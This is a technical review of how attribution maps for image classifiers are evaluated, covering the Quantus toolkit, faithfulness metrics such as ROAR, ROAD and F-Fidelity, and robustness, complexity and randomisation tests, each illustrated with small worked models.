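Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that would let other researchers reproduce an attribution and judge whether it suits the question. A report of a Quantus score would also need to include the metric's settings and the library version.

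Settings are harder to choose outside image classification. Black is a reasonable stand-in for a missing pixel, but a person's age or income has no equally obvious replacement. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses five metrics, including Quantus' Faithfulness Estimate, to test explanations of tabular models.

### Other toolkits

*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) counts Quantus among the most comprehensive toolkits for evaluating explanations, but other toolkits now supply data as well as metrics. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), OpenXAI tests attribution methods on models trained on real-world datasets. XAI-Units is also a toolkit, and tests methods under more controlled conditions, on models ranging from simple networks to large language models. Wan and colleagues also list XAI-Bench and Saliency-Bench, which combine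 selected datasets with metrics. Fixed data makes scores from different papers easier to compare, although the results may not carry over to other data.

*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) compares six toolkits. It counts 36 metrics in Quantus, one fewer than in the list for version 0.6.0, and 17 in time_interpret. A third toolkit, XTSC-Bench, takes all 11 of its metrics from Quantus. Quantus also gives access to 26 attribution methods from other libraries, but none of its methods or metrics is specific to time series. Time_interpret has nine such methods and two such metrics.

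Peter and colleagues also found that the maps can depend heavily on the software used to compute them. They ran Integrated Gradients on the same heart-signal classifier with two libraries, Captum and Zennit, using a reference signal of zeros and 50 steps in both. The two sets of attributions should have been nearly identical, but their average rank correlation over 443 recordings was −0.14.

Quantus can use either library to compute maps, so its users should report which one they chose. But the problem may not be common, since four other attribution methods gave identical results in different toolkits when the settings matched. The ROC area, the only metric that Peter and colleagues could compare, was also consistent between Quantus and time_interpret.

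Other metrics may not match as well. PnPXAI, another toolkit, has a metric based on the same 2020 paper as Quantus' Faithfulness Correlation. By default, PnPXAI takes 150 samples per image and uses a grid to decide which areas to hide, while Quantus takes 100 samples and replaces 224 individual pixels in each. The *User guidelines* acknowledge that the inventors of the metrics have not verified Quantus' versions. Differences are likely because the original papers often left out the code, the settings or even the exact definition.

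### Versions and maintenance

Hedström and colleagues released the latest version of Quantus, 0.6.0, on 21 July 2025. It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and supports images, tables and time series, though not with every metric. Version 0.6.0 added initial support for text classifiers from Hugging Face, a popular source of ready-made models. It also processes images in batches for five faithfulness metrics, and the developers report a twelvefold speed-up.

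Peter and colleagues' review, based on a search from December 2025, gave Quantus full marks for maintenance and documentation. There has been no new release since, so development appears to have slowed. People still use the library. The download counter pepy.tech recorded about 1,400 downloads in a recent month, including automated ones.

Over a recent three-month period, at least 5% of downloads were still of versions before 0.3.0, which can give different scores with the same code. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus* shows that version 0.3.0 replaced the default normalisation because the old one treated positive and negative values differently. If each sign has its own scale, values of +4 and −2 can become +1 and −1, and taking absolute values then makes them equal.

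Version 0.2.0 added an error message for unrecognised settings. Before that, a user could misspell a setting and unknowingly run the metric with its default value. Version 0.3.2 corrected how IROF removes and counts superpixels, so IROF scores from before and after that release may not be comparable.

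## How is faithfulness measured, and what distorts the score?

Most faithfulness metrics use the same procedure. The evaluator ranks the features of an input by attribution, replaces the highest-ranked ones with a baseline value and records the model's output, then repeats this with the next few until none of the original features are left. The evaluator then reduces the curve of outputs to a single number. These metrics don't require anyone to mark the object in the image, so a map that highlights the grass behind a cow can score well if the network relied on the grass.

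Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) describe the procedure in general form in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They divide the features into K equal-sized groups, ordered from the highest total attribution (S₁) to the lowest (S_K). After step k, the model receives an input in which every feature from S₁ to S_k has been replaced. The user chooses the group size. Large groups give a coarse curve, but removing only a few pixels at a time is slow and can work like an adversarial attack, a change too small to notice that still alters the prediction.

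### A model with four features

Take the model f = 4a + 3b + 2c + d, with all four inputs equal to 1. Its output is 10. With a baseline value of 0, removing the features in the right order (a first) gives outputs of 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. The reverse order gives 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0. The area under the first curve is

(10 + 6)/2 + (6 + 3)/2 + (3 + 1)/2 + (1 + 0)/2 = 15

and the area under the second is 25. The smaller area goes with the better ranking, because the output falls sooner.

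With a baseline value of 1, each replacement leaves the input unchanged. The output stays at 10 and the area is 40 in both orders, so the score doesn't depend on the ranking. The penguin with the black back posed the same problem, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against using a black baseline for images with a black background.

### What each metric calculates

Below, eᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and x∖S is the input x after the features in the set S have been replaced.

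**Pixel flipping**, which Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, note is also known as deletion, removes the features with the highest attribution first. Hedström and colleagues summarise the curve by its area:

area = Σₖ (yₖ + yₖ₊₁)/2 × (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ)

Here yₖ is the output after step k and pₖ is the number or share of features removed by that step. Only the order of the attributions matters. Region Perturbation, IROF and Selectivity do the same with larger areas of the image.

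**Insertion** starts from a blank input and restores the features with the highest attribution first, so a larger area is better. It produces the same images as removing the least important features first, in reverse order. Both give an area of 25 for the correct order in the example.

**Faithfulness correlation** takes many random sets of features and compares their total attribution with the drop in output when they are all replaced:

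corr over S of ( Σ eᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x∖S) )

Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the attributions as well as their order, and it assumes that the effects of features add up. Sensitivity-n is almost the same test, repeated for feature sets of different sizes. The sets can easily be too small. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, faithfulness correlation failed to separate eleven attribution methods (p = 0.57), and each set had only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels. Replacing 0.4% of a photograph at scattered points probably changes the output so little that noise dominates the correlation.

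**Faithfulness estimate** replaces one feature, or one block of features, at a time and calculates the same kind of correlation:

corr over i of ( eᵢ, f(x) − f(x∖{i}) )

It assumes that a feature's effect on its own is its importance.

**Monotonicity** starts from a blank input and adds features from lowest attribution to highest. One version, which Stassin and colleagues call Monotonicity Arya, checks whether the class probability rises as features are added. Monotonicity Nguyen instead measures how uncertain the probability becomes when a feature is unknown.

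**Infidelity** subtracts a random amount Iᵢ from each feature and measures how far the attributions are from predicting the result:

mean over I of ( Σ Iᵢeᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Lower is better. The attributions have to be on the right scale, which none of the metrics above require.

**Sufficiency** is the name of two different tests. Work on text classifiers usually measures how much output is lost when only the top features remain, f(x) − f(top features only). The Quantus metric removes nothing. It finds other inputs with a similar attribution map and reports how many of them have the same predicted class:

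sufficiency(x) = (inputs with a similar map and the same prediction) / (inputs with a similar map)

It assumes that similar maps should mean similar decisions, which is doubtful for images because a cat and a dog in the same position could have nearly the same heatmap.

**ROAD**, short for "remove and debias", measures accuracy over a whole set of images after removing the top p% of pixels from each:

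ROAD(p) = (images still classified correctly) / (all images)

It fills the gaps with estimates from neighbouring pixels, and assumes that these estimates remove the evidence without making the image look odd.

The four-feature model shows how much these definitions differ. With a baseline value of 0, the table compares a correct map, the same map with every number doubled, and a map in the reverse order.

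| Score | Map (4, 3, 2, 1) | Map (8, 6, 4, 2) | Map (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, lower is better | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Insertion, higher is better | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Faithfulness correlation, all pairs | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Monotonicity (Arya) | pass | pass | pass |
| Infidelity, one feature at a time, lower is better | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Output lost when the top two features remain, lower is better | 3 | 3 | 7 |

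The doubled map has a worse infidelity score than the reversed one, although it ranks every feature correctly. All three maps pass the Monotonicity test because each feature raises the output, whatever order they come in, so passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

### Features that overlap or interact

In that model, each feature has a fixed effect. Features in photographs rarely do, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and parts of an object can be redundant. For example, a bird's beak and tail can each be enough to identify it.

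Suppose f = 3 × max(a, b) + 2c, again with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline value of 0. The output is 5. Removing a or b alone doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 3. Removing c lowers it by 2.

The best order now differs between pixel flipping and insertion. For pixel flipping, removing c first, then a and b, gives outputs of 5, 3, 3 and 0 and an area of 8.5, the best possible. For insertion, the best order is a, c, b, which gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 5 and an area of 10.5, but this order is the worst possible for pixel flipping. Both results are valid, because removing c alone lowers the output most, while a or b alone gives the highest output.

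The correlations differ even more sharply. The Shapley values are 1.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 2 for c. Faithfulness estimate gives this map a score of 1, because c has the highest attribution and is the only one that causes a drop when removed alone. Faithfulness correlation over pairs gives it −1, because removing a and b, the pair with the lowest total attribution, causes the largest drop.

Features that depend on each other cause the opposite error. If f = a × b and a = b = 1, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0. These two drops add up to 2, but removing both features together lowers the output by only 1. Each feature needs an attribution of 1 to match the single removals, but the two attributions have to add up to 1 to match the joint removal. No pair of numbers does both, so infidelity can't reach zero if the test includes both kinds of removal.

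### Drops caused by strange images

Even a correct ranking of independent features can get a misleading score. The output may fall because the removed pixels contained evidence, or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. In the second case, we can learn little about the pixels from the network's output. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels was evidently enough to classify most of the photographs, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

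A method can score higher on faithfulness by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) includes a random map in a pixel-flipping comparison and concludes that the loss of information and the isolation of the remaining pixels each lower the model's output. Stassin and colleagues find that gradient methods, whose maps consist of scattered dots, usually beat other methods on faithfulness metrics. They advise using these metrics to compare only methods with similar-looking maps.

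*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports pixel-flipping curves for Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP on two networks. The Integrated Gradients curve drops fastest at first, then levels off. The paper links this pattern to adversarial examples, which it did not find with the other two methods. A few highly sensitive pixels can ruin a prediction even if they are a small part of what the network recognised.

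Replacements that blend in have the opposite problem, because they may leave the evidence in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less information from the network than filling them all with the same colour, whichever colour was used. The gap grew as the superpixels became smaller, since a small patch is often almost uniform already.

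Another option is to keep the strange images but give them less weight. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) does this in both RISE and the deletion score. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the modified RISE improves the ordinary deletion score by 14% and the modified score by 25%. The 14% gain is better evidence, because the modified score shares its correction with the method being tested.

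### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top t% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better attribution method.

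They repeated this for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), and trained five networks each time. As controls, they used random maps and the output of an edge detector.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random maps on any of the three datasets, and often did worse. SmoothGrad didn't help. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better than random. Squaring the maps without adding noise made them only slightly better than random.

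ROAR measures a retrained network, not the one under study. Suppose a network recognises cows only by the grass, and a map correctly highlights the grass. After ROAR removes the grass, the retrained network can learn to recognise the animal instead. Its accuracy barely changes, so the correct map gets a poor score. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the point more generally, describing ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. But they argue that a fall in accuracy very likely means the removed pixels mattered to the original network too.

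Their test on artificial data has the same ambiguity. It uses a linear model and 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they count as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

They take this as support for retraining. However, the uninformative features share a source of noise with the informative ones, and a model can use them to cancel that noise. In a simpler version, let x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where the label depends only on z and η is noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. The feature x₂ contains no information about the label, but the model depends on it, and replacing it with 0 lets the noise back in. The early fall in accuracy in the 16-feature test may likewise correctly show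 that the model was using those 12 features. The "worst" ranking therefore depends on whether we are explaining the data or the model.

### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining also introduces a new distortion. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR replaces the object with a uniform patch. The retrained network can then read the class from the patch's position, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

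To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, black-and-white images showing which pixels an attribution method would remove. They used masks for photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal and filling, then

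I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the evaluator wants to measure, is how much the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second is how much the mask's shape reveals about the class. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero when the mask is visible in the filled image, as it is when the fill is a fixed colour.

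Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps so that the mask is hard to see. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.8 and the diagonal ones all 0.2, the missing pixel becomes 3.2/6 + 0.8/12 = 0.6. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, their equations depend on one another, so they have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then makes the filled pixels harder to recognise.

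To check whether this helped, the researchers ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became much more similar:

| Order of removal | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
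|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

*Correlation between rankings with and without retraining*

Because retraining now made little difference, Rong and colleagues dropped it to create ROAD. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR.

The new filling also changed the ranking of methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients moved from last to first among Integrated Gradients and its three noise-averaged variants once the new filling replaced a fixed colour. Part of SmoothGrad's poor reputation from ROAR may therefore come from leaking masks, though Hooker and colleagues used larger images and different datasets.

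Agreement between the two orders is a limited goal, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. The model with overlapping features showed that they can also disagree for good reasons. Rong and colleagues accept that some inconsistencies remain and that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. All eight methods they tested were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so the experiment doesn't establish how well ROAD compares those methods with Grad-CAM, whose maps are much smoother.

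### Better scores from blurred maps

The smoothness of an attribution map affects its faithfulness score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) presents an attribution method that scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR. After its maps were smoothed, the method did about as well as Grad-CAM.

Song, Cha and Seo tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026). They made 81 comparisons, using three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN house numbers and CUB-200 birds), nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring the maps improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods, another way to smooth a map, improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. Many of the gains were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, showed no clear pattern.

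Song and colleagues argue that these gains can't reflect better knowledge of the network. The blur has no access to the network, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it can't add information about the network to the map. They also construct an example in which the features are two independent coin flips and the label is the first flip. A map that points to the first feature regardless of what the model does gets the best possible ROAR score.

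The theorem alone doesn't prove that the gains are undeserved, because blurring can average out noise and improve the ranking of the pixels without adding information. Similarly, reversing a map makes it much worse without changing how much information it contains.

Their control with two kinds of random map is more persuasive. One removes random single pixels and the other removes a random rectangle of the same area. Neither contains any information about the network. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on CUB-200, where lower counts as better:

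| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle scores 43 points better at 50% because it can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave the bird recognisable. A method that produces compact maps can therefore beat one that produces scattered maps on ROAR without being more faithful. ROAD doesn't remove this advantage, because it fills gaps using neighbouring pixels, which is enough to estimate a single missing pixel but not to reconstruct a whole bird.

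Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. Comparing each method's maps with random maps of similar smoothness would also help, because it would show how much of the score comes from smoothness alone.

### Separating the removal strategy from the ranking

Each of these repairs fills the gaps in one way, and a different way could still change the ranking. The options range from filling in the mean to generating a plausible replacement with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) look for a score that depends less on this choice.

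They combine both orders of removal in a measure called symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = (area, least important first) − (area, most important first)

For the four-feature model, a correct map scores 25 − 15 = 10 and a reversed one scores −10. If unfamiliar images lower both curves by the same amount at every step, subtracting one area from the other cancels the effect. Blücher and colleagues report that the measure gives consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies.

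The cancellation is exact only if strangeness depends on how many pixels are missing, not which ones. A compact hole and a scatter of dots may look strange to different degrees, which would leave some of the distortion. The measure also can't correct for an uninformative baseline. With a baseline value of 1 in the four-feature model, both areas are 40 and the result is 0 for every map. The measure also combines into one score which features the model can't do without and which are enough on their own, though these can be different features.

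### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Like ROAR, *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses further training, but it avoids ROAR's leak. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with random gaps, so that the copy learns to handle missing pixels. Because the gaps don't depend on any attribution map, their shape can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to compare all the methods.

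The test then removes only a random part of the highlighted pixels and never more than the copy saw in training. If s pixels are highlighted, the image has N pixels, and training removed at most a share β of them, the share of highlighted pixels to remove is

α = min(α₀, βN/s)

where α₀ is the share the evaluator would otherwise use. For example, in an image of 1,000 pixels with 500 highlighted, α₀ = 0.5 would remove 250. If β is 0.1, the limit is 100 pixels, so α falls to 0.2. The score is the drop in accuracy, averaged over random choices of which pixels to remove. A companion score removes pixels outside the highlighted area, where a small drop is better.

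To test the metric itself, Zheng and colleagues needed attribution maps whose order of quality they knew. They took the maps from one method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, which gave six versions from intact to pure noise. A good metric should rank the intact maps first and the pure noise last. The table shows the correlation with that order when the test removes the highlighted pixels, with the sign set so that 1 is correct and −1 is exactly backwards:

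| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards. The masks are a likelier cause than the advantage of smooth maps, because they leak information through their shape. An intact Grad-CAM map leaves a hole with a recognisable shape, which noise destroys. If the advantage of smooth maps were the cause, adding noise should have made the scores worse. Removal without retraining probably fails for another reason, since noise scatters the gaps and scattered gaps make the images less like those the network was trained on.

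F-Fidelity was the best of the four here, but its 0.60 is still well short of a correct order. On Tiny ImageNet, random partial removal did just as well without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to matter only in some cases.

Keeping the highlighted pixels and removing some of the others was much easier, and all four metrics got the order right on both image datasets. The same test was difficult on Boiler, a set of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, so it isn't a general solution. On Boiler, the correlation with the correct order was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for random partial removal and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

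Maps with added noise are also an easier test than real comparisons. A metric can distinguish a map from a noisier copy of itself and still be biased between compact Grad-CAM maps and scattered gradient maps. Someone choosing between those methods needs a metric without that bias.

F-Fidelity also has a milder form of one of ROAR's weaknesses, because it tests a fine-tuned copy of the network instead of the original. Training on images with gaps may teach the copy to rely on more of the object than the original did, so a map faithful to the original could score lower. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by including such images in the network's original training and then explaining that same network. Hesse and colleagues did this by removing parts from half of the birds in their training images. The approach doesn't help anyone who has to explain a network already in use.

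## What do the robustness, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic scores reward?

The robustness, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics in Quantus need no object masks. They don't measure where the attribution lies or what happens when the highlighted pixels are removed, and a map can score very well on each of them without explaining anything. A four-pixel image is enough to show this.

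Below, f(x) is the network's output for the image x, E(x) is the attribution map, and ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

### Robustness

Robustness metrics alter the image slightly, recompute the map and measure how much it changed. If x′ is an altered copy of x, then

local Lipschitz estimate = max over x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

max-sensitivity = max over x′ of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x‖

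Lower is better for both max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. Suppose all four pixels have the value 1, so ‖x‖ = 2, and the map is 0 0 0 1. One altered copy differs from the image by 0.1 and has the map 0 0 0.2 0.8. Another differs by only 0.01 and has the map 0 0 0.05 0.95. The maps change by 0.28 and 0.071. Max-sensitivity is the larger map change divided by ‖x‖, which is 0.14 and comes from the first copy. The local Lipschitz estimate divides each map change by the change in the image and takes the larger ratio, which is 7.1 and comes from the second copy.

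Relative stability makes a similar comparison with relative changes:

relative stability = relative change in the map / change in the input, the internal representation or the output

Hedström and colleagues list a separate metric for each of the three denominators. When the output is in the denominator, a map can change a lot without penalty as long as the class scores also change a lot.

Hedström and colleagues define robustness only for input changes that leave the network's output roughly the same, because a map should change when the network starts to behave differently. If a tiny alteration turns the prediction from "cat" to "dog", a map that stays the same is probably wrong for one of the two images.

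Even this condition can be too weak. For example, the model f = max(a, b) returns the larger of two inputs. If b = 1 and a falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the output barely changes, but the model switches from returning a to returning b. The gradient map correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 1.41/0.02 = 71. Shapley values with a baseline of zero change only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.495, 0.505), for a ratio of 0.8. Both maps are correct, but the Shapley values get a better robustness score because they divide up the whole output, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change.

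A poor score is more useful when the instability comes from the attribution method. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues measured an average max-sensitivity of 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for ordinary Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19. They blame the high ViT-B/16 score on a fraction in the Grad-CAM++ formula whose denominator can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other patch. This explanation is plausible because Grad-CAM lacks that fraction and is far more stable on the same network.

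A typical map is more stable than the average suggests, though. When the ViT-B/16 test was repeated on 100 images, the median score was 2.0 and the worst was 523. If a report gives only the mean, a handful of images can determine a method's rank.

### Complexity

Complexity metrics use only the numbers in the map. Let D be the number of pixels and e₁ to e_D the absolute attributions, sorted from smallest to largest.

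**Sparseness** is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

Gini = Σ (2i − D − 1) eᵢ / (D × Σ eᵢ)

**Entropy** treats each pixel's share of the total attribution, pᵢ = eᵢ / Σ eⱼ, as a probability:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

**Effective complexity** counts the pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold.

For the map 0 0 0 1, only the last term of the Gini index is nonzero, so the index is (8 − 4 − 1) × 1 / (4 × 1) = 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. For D pixels, the maximum is (D − 1)/D, which is almost 1 for a photograph. The entropy is 0 because one pixel has the whole total and ln 1 = 0. For a uniform four-pixel map, the Gini terms cancel to 0 and the entropy reaches its maximum, ln 4 = 1.39.

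In their paper on meta-evaluation, Hedström and colleagues give the formula above for the Gini index and also a version with an extra factor of D − 1 in the denominator. The second version would give 0.25 for the same map and is probably a misprint.

| Map | Gini index (higher is simpler) | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Pixels with over 5% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
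| 0 0 1 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 2 3 6 9 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 4 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 3 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 4 |

The Gini index and entropy rank the maps 2 3 6 9 and 0 1 1 1 in opposite orders. The map 2 3 6 9 is simpler by the Gini index because its largest values stand out, while 0 1 1 1 is simpler by entropy because one of its pixels is zero. Effective complexity depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 30% of the total instead of 5%, no pixel in the uniform map reaches it, so the most spread-out map counts as the simplest.

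None of these formulas contains f, so they can't measure whether the network used only a few pixels. If f = a + b + c + d and all four inputs are equal, the correct map is uniform and gets the worst possible score on both the Gini index and entropy. The scores reward maps that are easy to read, which is a reasonable goal but different from rewarding correct maps.

### Stable maps, sparse maps and a map that never changes

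In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, robustness and sparseness favoured opposite methods. LIME was the sparsest, with Gini indices of 0.76 to 0.90 across the eight networks, but its max-sensitivity was among the worst, at 1.27 to 3.18. RISE had the best average rank for max-sensitivity, with scores of 0.19 to 0.44, but its Gini indices were only 0.02 to 0.04, so its maps were almost uniform. (Sparseness also depends on resolution, since coarse maps can look sparser.)

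A nearly flat map can be stable for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose altering the image changes the map from 1 2 3 4 to 1 2 4 3. The change has length 1.41. Evaluators often divide by the largest value to put maps on the same scale, which gives 1.41/4 = 0.35. If we add 10 to every value in both maps, the same two pixels still swap values, but the change is now 1.41/14 = 0.10. RISE's random masks give some attribution to every pixel, even those the network ignores, which may explain part of RISE's stability.

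Attention Rollout, which traces a transformer's attention back to the image patches, had the lowest max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16, at 0.09. But its maps were close to flat, and their peak fell inside the object's box in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point.

The extreme case is a method that returns 0 0 0 1 for every image and every network, without running the network. The map never changes, so it gets the best possible robustness score, 0, on the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative stability. It also gets the best possible complexity scores, with a Gini index of 0.75 and an entropy of 0, because no four-value map can be sparser.

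Robustness and complexity scores, even together, therefore aren't enough to justify choosing a method. The pointing game had a similar weakness with the map that always peaks at the centre, but that map's score depended on where the objects were. The constant map gets perfect robustness and complexity scores on any dataset. These scores are more useful for choosing between maps that have already passed a test of whether they depend on the network.

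### Randomisation

Randomisation tests provide one such check. The model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and compares each new map with the original:

MPRT = average over layers of corr(E(x) for the trained network, E(x) for the randomised network)

The random logit test leaves the network alone and changes the class:

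random logit score = corr(E(x) for the predicted class, E(x) for another class)

In both, a lower correlation is better. The constant map gets a correlation of 1 and fails.

The random logit test also has exceptions. Two breeds of dog may share most of their evidence, in which case correct maps for them should be similar. In a network with two classes whose scores are f and −f, the gradient maps are exact negatives of each other. Their correlation is −1, the best possible result, if signs are kept, and 1, the worst, if absolute values are taken.

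Adebayo and colleagues introduced the parameter test in 2018. They ran it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks trained on images of digits and clothes. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, until no learned parameters were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomised, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

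In Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels with values 0 0 0 1, and the gradient at the last pixel is g. Gradient × Input gives 0 0 0 g, so only the last pixel is highlighted for any network where g is not zero. The network's parameters affect only the sign and size of g. Adebayo and colleagues similarly conclude that the image dominates the product, especially when most of the image is black.

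In a second test in the same paper, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, although accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attribution to most of a digit, and Integrated Gradients changed mainly in sign. The researchers compare the test to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised can't have described the relation between scan and diagnosis.

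Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the parameter test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of Gradient × Input whose map no longer shows the bird once any layer is randomised. The variant does better on this test, but a map of pure noise would not show the bird either.

### The objection about the task

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that every method they tested that left gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to randomised parameters. This fits the failure of Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. But the same method could perform very differently on another model or task, so a single failure may not reflect a fixed property of the method.

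Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explain how the task can distort the test's result. They treat the test as a causal question about how much replacing a random network with a trained one changes the map.

effect of the model = average map with the trained network − average map with the random network

The task can make this effect look smaller than it is. When the image is a white digit on a black background, a trained network uses the digit, and a random network also responds mostly to it because the image contains nothing else. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike.

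A different task could separate them. Suppose the class depends on a small mark in the corner and the digit is irrelevant. A map of the trained network should highlight the mark, while a map of the random network might still highlight the digit. A method that highlights the digit in both cases fails much more clearly than it would on ordinary digit images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the 2018 experiments do not fully establish that the failing methods are insensitive to the network.

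This is a good argument against treating every failure as evidence of insensitivity. But it doesn't fully explain Guided Backpropagation's failure, because the method's maps also hardly changed on ImageNet photographs, where a map could highlight many more regions than in an image of a digit on a black background.

### The objections about noise and the order of layers

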